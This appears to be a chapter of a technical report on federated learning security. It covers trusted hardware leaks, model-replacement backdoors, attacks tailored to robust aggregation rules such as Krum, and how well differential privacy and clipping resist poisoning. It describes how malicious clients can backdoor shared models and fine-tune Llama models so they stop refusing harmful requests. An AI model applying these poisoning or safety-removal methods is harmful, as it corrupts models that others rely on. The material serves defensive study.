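The proposed solution is to run the sensitive part of the server's work in a trusted execution environment. The processor encrypts the environment's memory and is supposed to keep out even the machine's operator. In a process called remote attestation, it also signs a digital fingerprint of the loaded program, using a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. A phone can compare this fingerprint with that of a published program whose code outsiders have inspected.

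In the design by Eichner and colleagues, a program called the ledger runs in such an environment and holds the decryption keys. Before uploading data, a phone checks the ledger's attestation and a policy that lists the permitted computations. One example policy allows a single sum with an epsilon of at most 1 and a delta of at most 10⁻¹⁵. The phone then encrypts its data and attaches the policy. Any program that processes the data must first prove its identity to the ledger, which releases the key only if the policy allows it, and records each use. Restarting the ledger to erase that record also destroys the keys.

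This offers the accuracy of central noise without requiring clients to trust the operator's assurances. But it can also depart from the usual idea of federated learning, in which records stay with their holders. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could upload encrypted data to train models that are too large to send to the phones, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) describes a prototype for such training. The secrecy of the uploaded records would then depend on the hardware.

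Google has so far reported more progress with statistics than with training models. In *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025) announced a version that analyses data from users' devices. In *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) then described a production system that mainly counts and adds up data by group, sometimes after a language model has summarised each upload. Phones accept only programs and policies that appear in a public log, so the operator cannot secretly give some phones a different version. According to Tandon (2026), Google's production work runs on ordinary processors with a language model of four billion parameters, and speed and memory are serious obstacles for models above 20 billion.

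### Leaks and attacks on the hardware

Bell-Clark and colleagues at Google found that an insider could get round differential privacy in the company's own system by measuring the length of encrypted messages. In their example, the system counts which apps people use on which kind of phone. The insider fills the data with fake Android users and adds one real person who uses Reddit. The message between two servers is 190 bytes long if that person has an Android phone, but 217 bytes if they have an iPhone, because the system has to create a new group. The insider learns which phone the person has without decrypting anything, before the system adds noise to the result.

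Google's software now adds a random amount of padding to these messages. Bell-Clark and colleagues also designed a defence against a similar leak through memory use, but they list four other leaks as open research problems, including those through message timing and memory access patterns.

In 2025, several research teams attacked the hardware itself. KU Leuven reported that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had extracted sensitive information from protected Intel and AMD servers with a device that sits between the processor and the memory and cost less than 50 euros. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked newer servers with equipment that cost less than $1,000. They also obtained keys that let them forge attestations for Intel's technology, so that a program could pass the check while running without protection. They concluded that their results affected nearly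 all commercially available server environments.

Both manufacturers consider such physical attacks out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's earlier position. The security expert Bruce Schneier disagrees, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that physical access is exactly the threat these environments are supposed to withstand.

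The attacks require physical access to the machine, so intruders who break in over the internet cannot carry them out, and remote attestation is still useful against them. But clients in federated learning wanted attestation so that they would not have to trust the operator, and an operator with its own data centre has physical access. Eichner and colleagues excluded physical attacks partly because they required "a very high degree of sophistication". The low cost of the 2025 attacks weakens that argument.

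One response is to stop relying on the hardware alone. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a Google system that runs secure aggregation inside a trusted execution environment. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, whereas earlier protocols required it to stay online for several rounds. Small committees of phones help decrypt the total, which includes differential privacy noise. The server never decrypts an individual contribution, even inside the trusted environment, so an attacker who compromises the hardware still has to break the cryptography. Google plans to use the system to measure how well Android's on-device safety features work. The system computes sums, and Gascón and Raykova are still looking for ways to support other computations.

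## Poisoning and backdoors in federated learning

Secure aggregation and trusted hardware keep clients' data secret but do not show whether a client trained honestly. The server cannot check the clients' records for forged data, yet it combines their updates into a model that all of them will use.

### Updates the server cannot check

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) explains why controlling a client gives an attacker more power than forging records alone. A client controls its data, its training settings and the update it sends, and it can change all of these from round to round. The federated learning software of the time did not verify that clients had trained correctly. The server also cannot simply reject unusual updates, because federated learning is meant to learn from clients with different data. A bank that lends mainly to farmers will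 send different updates from one that lends to office workers, even if both are honest.

An attacker who can only forge records has to send whatever update those records produce. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, give the example of a model component that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can replace that gradient with any value.

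Untargeted poisoning is an attack that makes the model worse for everybody. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed, because nobody knows how accurate the model would have been without the attack. If a model could have reached 85% but reaches only 80%, its operator may believe 80% is the best it can do.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues studied backdoors, mainly ones triggered by features that occur in unaltered inputs. In their examples, an image classifier labels cars with racing stripes as birds, and a phone keyboard suggests a chosen brand after certain words. In a credit model, the trigger could be an employer's name, and applicants who work there would get loans without knowing about the backdoor.

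### Model replacement

If a client trains on backdoor examples and sends the result, averaging with the other clients' updates removes most of the effect. Model replacement, the attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues developed, compensates for this in advance. Let G be the current shared model, X the backdoored model that the attacker wants everyone to have, and m the number of clients in the round. If the server takes a plain average, the attacker submits

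G + m(X − G)

Averaging divides the attacker's change by m. If the other clients return models close to G, the new shared model is therefore close to X. In the general formula, the factor is n/η instead of m, where n is the total number of clients and η (eta) sets how strongly the server applies their updates.

Suppose ten banks with equal numbers of records train a credit model. One input is 1 if the applicant asks for exactly 13,370 yuan and 0 otherwise. Its parameter is 0 because requesting this amount is unrelated to risk. A dishonest bank wants the parameter to be −0.9, so that requesting this amount lowers the predicted risk by 0.9. If it submits −0.9 and the other nine submit 0, the average is only −0.09. If it submits 10 × (−0.9) = −9 instead, the average is −0.9, and the backdoor is in place after one round.

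The attack works best late in training, when the honest clients' changes are small and roughly cancel. They did not cancel in the tests reported in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020), so the researchers used a factor between 1 and the number of clients. The attack needed a higher factor when the clients' data were more alike. An attacker who does not know the right factor can raise it each round and check whether the backdoor works.

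Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 images with 100 clients, ten per round. A single malicious update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing accuracy on other images. The rate then gradually fell as honest clients continued training. An attacker who controlled 1% of the clients and attacked whenever the server selected one did as well as an attacker who controlled 20% but could only poison data. In a word-prediction test with about 80,000 Reddit users as clients, controlling eight of them was enough for an average success rate of 50%.

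*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in practice, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. Attackers have found ways to make backdoors last. Neurotoxin, an attack covered in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2025), changes only parameters that honest clients rarely update, so later training is less likely to overwrite the backdoor. Another attack splits the trigger into parts and has each malicious client train on one part, and the finished model responds to the whole trigger.

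A submission of −9 among values near zero is easy to spot, so Bagdasaryan and colleagues also trained the malicious model to look normal. They gave it a combined error to minimise:

α × (error on ordinary and backdoor examples) + (1 − α) × (abnormality according to the server's detector)

A lower α puts more weight on avoiding detection. If the detector only measures the size of an update, the attacker can scale the update up to the permitted limit.

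### Robust aggregation

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule that limits the influence of abnormal updates. Suppose the nine honest banks in the example return −0.02, −0.01, −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.02. The dishonest bank returns −9, so the plain average is still −0.9.

The median rule sorts the ten values and takes the middle, which is 0. The trimmed mean removes the highest and lowest values before averaging. Removing one from each end drops −9 and 0.02, leaving an average of −0.0025. In a real model, each rule handles every parameter separately.

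Krum compares whole updates. For each client's update, the server adds up the squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, where n is the number of clients in the round and f is the assumed number of malicious clients. With ten clients and one assumed attacker, it uses seven neighbours. The server then adopts the single update with the lowest total. The dishonest bank's total is more than 500, while a bank that returned 0 has a total below 0.001, so the server adopts 0. A variant called Multi-Krum averages several low-scoring updates.

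In FLTrust, the server trains on a small dataset known to be clean to produce its own update. It then weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's update, giving no weight to those that differ by 90 degrees or more. The server also rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so an attacker can't gain influence by enlarging an update.

| Rule | Result in the example | Malicious clients tolerated in theory, out of ten |
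|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.9 | 0 |
| Median | 0 | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.0025 | 4, if it removes enough values |
| Krum | 0 | 3 |
| FLTrust | Depends on the clean data | No fixed number |

These limits follow from the conditions that Zhang, Liu and colleagues list. Shejwalkar and colleagues give a lower theoretical limit of 25% for Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean. FLTrust does not need an honest majority, but someone has to supply its clean data. Banks that adopted federated learning because they could not pool their records may struggle to agree on even a small shared sample.

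The theory for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also assumes that clients have similar data. Dang and colleagues explain that when the data differ strongly, honest updates are so scattered that malicious ones no longer stand out. The rule may even discard an honest update, such as one from a bank that lends to farmers. One partial remedy is to average the updates in small random groups and apply the rule to the group averages, which are less scattered.

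Discarding honest updates can lower accuracy even when nobody attacks. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared the aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 photos spread unevenly over 1,000 clients. Accuracy was 86.6% with the plain average and the trimmed mean, 86.2% with Multi-Krum and 84.2% with the median, but only 46.9% with Krum, which keeps only one update.

### Attackers who adapt to the rule

Attackers can design an update to pass a particular rule. In the "A Little Is Enough" attack, malicious clients estimate how much honest updates vary and shift each parameter within that range. In the example, −0.02 would look no more unusual than the value one honest bank returned. The effect on one parameter in one round is tiny, but the attackers repeat it across all parameters and many rounds.

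In 2020, Minghong Fang and colleagues published attacks tailored to individual rules. In the version for Krum, the malicious clients use their own honest training to estimate whether each parameter is about to rise or fall. They then submit

G − λs

where s is +1 for each parameter that should rise and −1 for each that should fall. They run Krum on their own updates to find a value of λ (lambda) at which it would still choose the harmful model. If they find none, they add more harmful models. These lie close together, so Krum counts them as one another's neighbours. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already found that Krum could make their backdoor attack stronger. Since Krum adopts one update whole, a malicious client that it chooses no longer has to overcome any averaging.

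Later attacks work even when the attacker does not know the aggregation rule. One makes the malicious update as harmful as possible while keeping its distance from every honest update below the largest distance between any two honest updates. A rule based on distance is then unlikely to reject it.

The 2025 benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations. Which attacks did the most damage depended on the dataset. Among attacks meant to ruin the model, subtle ones such as "A Little Is Enough" were the most effective on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, Fang's attack was among the most damaging, but so were two crude attacks, one that sends random noise and one that reverses the sign of every number. A defence that performs well on one dataset may therefore fail on another.

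### Secrecy against inspection

The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLTrust all require individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. In the ten-bank example, the server would receive only the sum, −9, which would be the same whether one bank had sent −9 and the rest 0 or all ten had sent −0.9. Bagdasaryan and colleagues stress that secure aggregation also prevents the server from tracing the culprit. The server can test the combined model, but ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal a backdoor.

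Any organisation that follows Chinese advice on both privacy and manipulation faces a conflict between the two. *Review on security threats and defense measures in federated learning* (Chen, Ren and Zhang, 2024) recommends checking whether updates are credible to defend against poisoning and backdoors, and using encryption and noise to defend against attacks on privacy. If encryption hides each update from the server, the server cannot check whether it is credible unless the designers add something else.

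The system could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a fact about hidden numbers without revealing them. A bank could prove that its masked update is no longer than a fixed limit, and the server would reject updates without a valid proof. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues list two approaches to secure federated learning, RoFL and ZKP-FL, that use such proofs. The proofs require extra computation, and a limit on length stops only the crudest attacks. If no bank may change a parameter by more than 0.1 in a round, the dishonest bank can move the average of ten by at most 0.01 per round, but the parameter could still reach −0.9 after 90 rounds if the honest banks did not push it back.

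A proof about one update also cannot replace Krum or the median, because these rules compare updates from different clients. A trusted execution environment could compare the updates without showing them to the server's operator, but attacks on the hardware could then expose them.

Another defence cleans the finished model and does not require individual updates. Chen and colleagues describe a form of pruning that removes abnormal neurons, limits extreme parameters and then trains the model a little more. They warn that the extra training may strengthen the backdoor. If the clients do this training, malicious clients can take part.

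### How hard it is to poison a production system

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, argued that most of this research exaggerated the danger to real systems. Published attacks assumed the attacker controlled up to 25% of the clients. For Google's Gboard keyboard, with about a billion installations, that would mean 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy and modify phones at about $25 each, rent a large botnet or hide malicious code in a popular app. They would also need engineers to keep up with changes in the training software. An attacker with that much access could make money more easily by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud.

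They considered it realistic for an attacker to write the updates of at most 0.01% of the clients, or to forge the data of at most 0.1%. They simulated systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, of which the server picked 25 to 50 per round. The table shows the accuracy they report for the plain average, which they say was the only rule applications used in practice.

| Data | No attack | Forged data, 0.1% of clients | Malicious updates, 0.01% of clients |
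|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photos | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase, shopping records | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Random selection explains much of this resilience. If 0.01% of clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, a malicious client takes part in only about one round in 200. But when one does, it can ruin a plain average with a single very large update. Shejwalkar and colleagues measured the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. This suits a server that tests every version and keeps the best one, but it would not show a collapse later in training. The loss of nine percentage points on the shopping records is also large enough to matter.

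Shejwalkar and colleagues found that realistic attacks reduced accuracy by no more than one percentage point when the server limited the length of each update, or used Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Limiting the length worked about as well as the more elaborate rules and took far less computation. They also ran a test of 5,000 rounds in which 0.1% of clients sent malicious updates, ten times the share they thought realistic. Accuracy was unaffected with Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points with the length limit. Capping how much data each client may contribute protected effectively against forged data.

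These results cover only untargeted poisoning. The eight Reddit users who planted a working backdoor were 0.01% of the clients, the same share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for malicious updates. Their attack shows that a share of attackers too small to ruin a model may be large enough to plant a backdoor. It does not show that a backdoor would get past the simple defence, because the server averaged the updates without limiting their length.

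Newer experiments have not settled the dispute. The 2025 benchmark includes every client in every round, which removes the protection that random client selection provides. Its results are therefore more relevant to small groups of institutions than to networks of phones.

For such groups, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that an attacker is unlikely to gain lasting control of a bank or hospital, because these institutions sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and face legal consequences if they cheat. They found forged customer data completely ineffective in this setting, even against a plain average, and did not test malicious updates because they considered them impractical. This argument depends on trust in the institutions. If one of the four banks did cheat, it would be 25% of the clients and would take part in every round. With four clients, Krum cannot tolerate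 any malicious client, and the median can tolerate only one.

### Attacks on the safety of language models

Companies can also use federated learning to fine-tune a language model on their own conversations. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, showed that malicious clients can make such a model answer dangerous requests. The researchers, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Peking University and Shanghai AI Laboratory, had the malicious clients train normally, but on harmful requests paired with helpful answers. The clients did not need to scale or alter their updates. The researchers took some pairs from BeaverTails, a public dataset meant for safety research, and generated others with an off-the-shelf language model.

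The main experiment had ten clients, three of them malicious, with 500 examples each. In each of 100 rounds, the server picked three clients, which trained small LoRA matrices for Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Ye and colleagues started from the version without safety training, so the attack mostly stopped the model from learning to refuse and did not have to undo existing refusal behaviour. They then gave the model harmful requests from a standard test and had another language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of answers judged safe when the honest clients used real chatbot conversations from the LMSYS-Chat dataset.

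| Training | Malicious data from BeaverTails | Generated malicious data |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66% | 66% |
| Attack, plain average | 26% | 11% |
| Attack, median | 24% | 14% |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 26% | 10% |
| Attack, Krum | 28% | 17% |
| Attack, then repair by the server | 84% | 83% |

The attack barely changed the model's helpfulness score, so ordinary quality tests would not have revealed it. The older defences did somewhat better on a cruder measure based on typical refusal phrases. One of them gained 15 points on this measure in a test with other conversations, but remained far below the level without an attack. The attack also worked with 50 and 100 clients when 30% of them were malicious.

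Ye and colleagues think the rules failed because honest and malicious clients teach the model nearly the same thing, which is to answer a request directly and in detail. When they compared the updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group. In one round, Krum gave no weight to two honest clients.

Their repair takes place after federated training. The server uses another language model to write harmful requests with safe answers and ordinary requests with helpful ones, then fine-tunes the shared model on 1,000 of these examples. When the server used the attacked model to write the examples, 73% of answers were safe. The repair needs only the combined model, so it works with secure aggregation. But it depends on the server knowing what kind of behaviour to correct, so a backdoor with an unknown trigger could survive it.

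Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-FedLLM*, found the same weakness in newer models. The safety score of the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 76% to 21% when 20% of the clients were malicious, and to 15% when 30% were. With 30% malicious clients, Multi-Krum raised the score only to 21%.

Tao and colleagues nevertheless distinguished malicious updates from honest ones. Before the federated training, they collected examples of both and trained a simple classifier on the changes in the first layer's LoRA matrices. The server then gave less weight to suspicious clients. With 30% malicious clients, three versions of this defence had safety scores of 66%, 76% and 77%, close to or above the level without an attack. This is compatible with the finding by Ye and colleagues, who compared the overall direction of the updates, because a classifier trained on labelled examples can detect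 differences that such a comparison misses.

The classifier needs examples of malicious updates in advance. An attacker who knows how it works could also train an update to pass it, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did with earlier detectors. The version that scored 77% relies on each client to train a separate set of LoRA matrices only for inspection, and a malicious client that controls its own software could train that set on harmless conversations. Because all three versions examine clients individually, the server cannot run them on updates hidden by secure aggregation.

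Shejwalkar and colleagues would consider it unrealistic for 20% or 30% of the clients in a phone network to be malicious, but in a group of ten companies that is only two or three. Those companies would not have to break into anything or write special software. A careless company that trained on unfiltered conversations full of harmful answers could accidentally do similar damage.

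## Whether differential privacy limits poisoning

Robust aggregation tries to reduce the influence of abnormal updates. Differential privacy limits the influence of every record or client, so it does not have to distinguish honest ones from malicious ones. A poisoned record can barely harm a model that no single record can change much. The 2021 white paper does not make this argument, but the argument is the best defence of CSET's summary, because it would mean that a privacy technique also helps against manipulation.

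### From one poisoned record to many

The definition of differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one record, but an attacker usually poisons several. An extension called group privacy covers this case. Let D₀ be the banks' clean data, D₁ the same data with one poisoned record, D₂ with two, and so on up to D_k. Each dataset differs from the next in one record. If delta is zero, applying the definition k times gives

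P[M(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · P[M(D₂) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · P[M(D_k) ∈ S]

A guarantee of ε for one record is therefore a guarantee of kε for k records.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a limit on the damage. They describe the attacker's aim by a cost, a number that falls as the model gets closer to what the attacker wants. If a fraud ring wants low risk scores for applicants with a certain profile, the cost can be the risk that the model predicts for them. Because training is random, the limit applies to the expected cost, the average over all the models that training could return. This average depends only on the probability that the cost exceeds each possible value, and k poisoned records cannot shrink any of these probabilities by more than a factor of e^(kε). For costs that are never negative, it follows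 that

expected cost after poisoning ≥ e^(−kε) × expected cost before poisoning

The table shows how far the expected cost could fall, as a percentage of its value with clean data.

| Poisoned records | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 37% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 61% | 0.7% | Practically 0 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.005% | Practically 0 |
| 50 | 0.7% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |

Suppose a model trained on clean data gives the fraud ring's profile an average risk of 0.8, and the banks refuse anyone above 0.5. With an epsilon of 0.1, four poisoned records could lower the average risk only to 0.54, so the ring would usually still be refused. Ten could lower it to 0.29, which would be enough to get the loans. With an epsilon of 1, a single record could in theory lower it to 0.29, and the bound for ten records is too loose to be useful.

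If the attacker wants to increase the model's error instead, the same reasoning shows that k poisoned records can multiply the expected error by at most e^(kε). With an epsilon of 0.1, ten poisoned records could make it at most about 2.7 times as large.

A delta above zero weakens the bound. In the fraud ring example, with an epsilon of 0.1, a delta of 1 in 100,000 has a negligible effect on the limit for ten records. But with 91 or more records, the bound no longer rules out an expected cost of zero.

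The bound holds for every possible attack, and the banks do not have to find the poisoned records. But it is useful only when epsilon is small and few records are poisoned.

Ma and colleagues also attacked simple private models, using an optimisation program to choose the most harmful changes to the training data. With an epsilon of 0.1, changing 10 of 317 records had little effect. With the same epsilon and a medical dataset of 310 patients, they made the model classify ten patients with abnormal vertebrae as normal in tests that allowed up to 100 changed records. With an epsilon of 1, changing 100 of 1,598 records was enough to raise the predicted quality of a poor wine.

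None of these attacks did as much damage as the bound allows. Ma and colleagues suggest two possible reasons: the proof does not account for how a particular model learns, and stronger attacks may exist.

### A guarantee against malicious clients

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, applied group privacy to whole clients. In their main setting, a trusted server clips each client's update and adds noise to the sum. A malicious client can send any update, but clipping limits the update's length.

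They asked how many malicious clients it would take to change the model's answer to a given input. Let p₁ be the model's average confidence in its preferred answer over many training runs, and p₂ its average confidence in the runner-up. If delta is zero, k malicious clients can at most divide p₁ by e^(kε) and multiply p₂ by e^(kε). The preferred answer therefore stays ahead as long as

k < ln(p₁/p₂) / (2ε)

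With an epsilon of 0.63 and confidences of 99% and 1%, the limit is about 3.6, so three malicious clients cannot change the answer. Lowering epsilon to 0.1 at the same confidences raises that number to 22. But a smaller epsilon requires more noise, which lowers the model's confidence in its answers. If the confidences fell to 60% and 40%, the guarantee at an epsilon of 0.1 would cover only two malicious clients.

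Xie and colleagues found the same trade-off in experiments. They trained a model with 200 clients to tell handwritten zeros from ones. The guarantee covered at most about four malicious clients, at an epsilon of about 0.63, where the model was 97% accurate on clean data. It covered fewer when privacy was stronger or weaker, and also when they split the data less evenly between the clients.

This guarantee is hard to use in practice. To estimate the average confidences, Xie and colleagues trained 1,000 models on the same private data. Adding up the epsilon for each model gives a total 1,000 times that of a single model. A company that trains only one model keeps its privacy guarantee but cannot reliably calculate how many malicious clients it can tolerate.

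Xie and colleagues also studied guarantees for individual records, where clients add the noise during their own training. These guarantees assume that malicious clients can forge data but still run the prescribed training program, so they do not cover a client that replaces the program and writes its own update.

### How clipping and noise affect backdoors

Experiments suggest that simple defences can work even when the mathematical guarantee is too weak to help. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, used digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with each person as one client. The server picked 30 clients per round. In the clipping tests, one of the 30 was always malicious and used model replacement to make the model classify certain people's sevens as ones. The attacker knew the clipping limit and kept its updates within it.

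Limiting each update to a length of 3 stopped the backdoor almost completely and barely affected accuracy on other digits. Most honest updates were shorter than 2, so the server rarely had to shrink them. The attacker had to enlarge its change 30-fold to keep averaging from diluting it, so the limit of 3 reduced its effect on the shared model to a change of only 0.1. A limit of 5 was too loose to stop the attack, but adding a little noise helped.

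Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, quantified this result. With a limit of 3, the attack's success rate fell from 89% to 5%. They then ran a similar experiment with 2,400 clients and added three other tasks. One client in each round was malicious. The table shows how often the backdoor worked, and the last column gives how much of the total reduction clipping achieved before the server added noise.

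| Task | No defence | Clipping | Clipping and weak noise | Share due to clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST, handwritten digits | 88% | 37% | 16% | 71% |
| CIFAR-10, photos | 90% | 26% | 14% | 84% |
| Reddit, word prediction (average of three backdoors) | 81% | 64% | 57% | 71% |
| Sentiment140, mood of tweets | 95% | 43% | 35% | 87% |

Clipping thus accounts for most of the reduction on all four tasks. The calculation somewhat favours clipping, because the noise could act only on what clipping had left. On the digits, noise removed more than half of the remaining success. But clipping alone did even better with a stricter limit of 3 instead of 5, reducing the success rate on the digits to 7% while accuracy stayed at about 90%.

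Weak noise does not protect privacy. Naseri and colleagues point out that the privacy loss adds up over the training rounds to a very large epsilon, and they found that neither clipping nor weak noise stopped inference attacks. They also tested settings with an epsilon small enough to be meaningful, shown in the next table. Local noise protects individual records and central noise protects whole clients, so the same epsilon gives a different guarantee in each case.

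| Defence | Digits: backdoor success | Digits: accuracy | Photos: backdoor success | Photos: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 92% | 90% | 84% |
| Local noise, ε = 3 (photos: 2.5) | 10% | 62–69% | 10% | 67% |
| Local noise, ε = 7.5 (photos: 7) | 47% | 82% | 43% | 79% |
| Central noise, ε = 3 (photos: 2.8) | 6% | 78% | 8% | 78% |
| Central noise, ε = 8 (photos: 6) | 38% | 83% | 48% | 82% |

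Naseri and colleagues give two different accuracy figures for the digits with local noise at an epsilon of 3, so the table shows a range. On the digits, central noise at an epsilon of 3 stopped the backdoor about as well as strict clipping, but accuracy was about 12 percentage points lower. At an epsilon of 8, central noise stopped the backdoor no better than loose clipping, and accuracy was still lower. A company that wants only to prevent backdoors should therefore try clipping first. One that already uses strong central noise for privacy also gets some protection against backdoors.

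Bagdasaryan and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion in 2018. Their backdoor survived central differential privacy when the attacker controlled at least 5% of the clients in a round. The backdoor was more sensitive to clipping than to noise, and the settings that stopped it made the model much less accurate. Naseri and colleagues also found that clipping worked less well against many attackers. When half of 100 clients were malicious, clipping reduced the backdoor's success on the digits from 98% to 47%, and weak noise reduced it to only 42%.

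Attackers have also adapted to clipping. *FTA* (2023) describes a backdoor attack with a flexible trigger that needs a much smaller change to the model than earlier attacks did. On three image datasets, clipping greatly weakened the earlier attacks but had less effect on this one.

Some later tests of "differential privacy" are really tests of clipping. *DOPA* (2025) presents a backdoor attack by a single client and tests it against a defence called differential privacy. This defence clips updates to a length of 1 but adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.0015, far too little for a useful privacy guarantee in most systems.

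### CAICT's cap on each user's data

The 2020 framework from CAICT's security institute contains a simpler version of the same idea. Wei and colleagues recommend that developers sample their training data and cap how much each user can contribute, so that unusual examples don't make up too much of the data, whether or not someone added them deliberately.

Wei and colleagues give the example of Gmail's spam filter, which learns from users' reports. Google's security researchers found four attempts between 2017 and 2018 to skew the filter by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate mail. Wei and colleagues write that capping each user's training data would effectively prevent this. With a cap of 20 reports, for example, an account that marked 10,000 spam messages as legitimate would have no more influence than one that marked 20.

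Both this cap and differential privacy limit how much one contributor can change the model. But the cap adds no noise, so it gives no privacy guarantee, and a model could still memorise one of the 20 messages. The cap also limits only the number of records, so a single extreme record could still produce a very large gradient, which clipping would shrink.

An attacker can get around the cap by opening more accounts. With 500 accounts, the spammer could submit 10,000 reports within the rule. The group privacy guarantee weakens in the same way, because its factor e^(kε) grows with every record or client the attacker controls. In both cases, the operator also has to make fake accounts hard to create.

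In federated learning, the server cannot count a client's records and has to rely on the number the client reports. A dishonest bank could claim to have a million borrowers to get more weight in the average. The server can cap each client's weight, but it cannot check whether the client's records are genuine.

### When stronger privacy helps the attacker

If clients add the noise themselves, stronger privacy can make poisoning easier. Cheu, Smith and Ullman showed this in 2019 for a broad class of systems with local differential privacy, in which each person randomises their data before sending it.

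Suppose a company collects answers from 10,000 phones on whether their owners have missed a loan payment. To protect the owners, each phone sometimes sends the wrong answer. With an epsilon of 0.1, it sends the right one with a probability of 52.5%. About 47.5% of the answers are then "yes" if nobody has missed a payment, and about 52.5% if everybody has. Because this range covers only five percentage points, the company has to multiply any excess over 47.5% by 20 to estimate the true share.

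That multiplication also applies to fake answers, so stronger privacy gives each phone an attacker controls more influence. Suppose nobody has missed a payment, but an attacker makes 100 of the phones always answer "yes". This adds about 52.5 "yes" answers, or 0.525 percentage points, and the company's estimate rises by 10.5 points. With weaker privacy, at an epsilon of 1, the estimate would rise by 1.6 points, and with no privacy protection it would rise by 1 point.

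*Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) presents attacks on systems that estimate how common certain items are or find the most popular ones. An attacker with fake accounts can make a chosen item look popular, and the attack generally works better when epsilon is smaller.

Adding noise on each phone in federated learning causes a similar problem. In a large model, the noise vector is much longer than the clipped update it hides, so a server that accepts noisy updates cannot enforce the original clipping limit. An attacker who controls a phone can leave out the noise and send a harmful update as long as an ordinary noisy one.

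Naseri and colleagues found that when attackers left out the local noise, the backdoor worked better than with no defence. When the attackers added the noise like everyone else, with 30 malicious clients out of 100, the backdoor's success on the digits fell from 97% to 35%, but accuracy also fell, from about 96% to 70%.

Noise can also hide malicious updates from a server that looks for abnormal ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, tested this with 120 clients, 20% of them malicious, on three image datasets and one tweet dataset. Honest clients added noise to protect their records, and the server used one of six defences against backdoors. The table shows the average success of three attacks.

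| Behaviour of the malicious clients | Average backdoor success |
|---|---|
| Leave out the noise | 51.9% |
| Add the required noise | 57.5% |
| Coordinate to look like honest, noisy clients | 90.3% |

Attackers' clients that left out the noise often stood out, but adding it as required weakened the backdoor. The coordinated attack avoided both problems. It hardly affected ordinary accuracy, which was about 90% on handwritten digits in most of the tests with an epsilon of 5.

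In these tests, more noise helped the attack, contrary to what the argument for differential privacy would suggest. On the digits, the coordinated attack succeeded almost every time at an epsilon of 5. At an epsilon of 10, which means less noise, its success rate fell to between 11% and 14% against three of the six defences, because there was less noise to conceal the malicious updates. Li and colleagues tried several countermeasures, but each made the model less accurate or weakened privacy.

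### Why both results hold

The proofs by Ma and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues assume that a trusted party limits each contribution and adds the noise after the attacker has acted. Under that assumption, an attacker can choose what to contribute but cannot change the limit or remove the noise. When each client adds its own noise, a malicious client controls the program that is supposed to add it. The privacy guarantee for honest clients' records still holds, but it does not limit what a malicious client can send.

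Unless the server uses secure aggregation, it can inspect each client's update before adding central noise, so the noise does not hide malicious updates. But if it discards updates that differ from the rest, one client's update can affect which others the server keeps. That client may then change the sum by more than the clipping limit, so the server may need more noise than the usual formula gives.

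For a network of phones, central noise with clipping is therefore the more promising combination. The mathematical guarantee may hold against only a few malicious phones, but clipping and averaging over thousands of honest ones can still weaken an attack by a larger group.

One of the two threats to the four banks is a fraud ring that takes out loans at honest banks to plant misleading records. The banks can limit the ring's influence by clipping each borrower's total contribution and adding noise during their own training, but a ring with dozens of members would soon exceed what the differential privacy guarantee covers.

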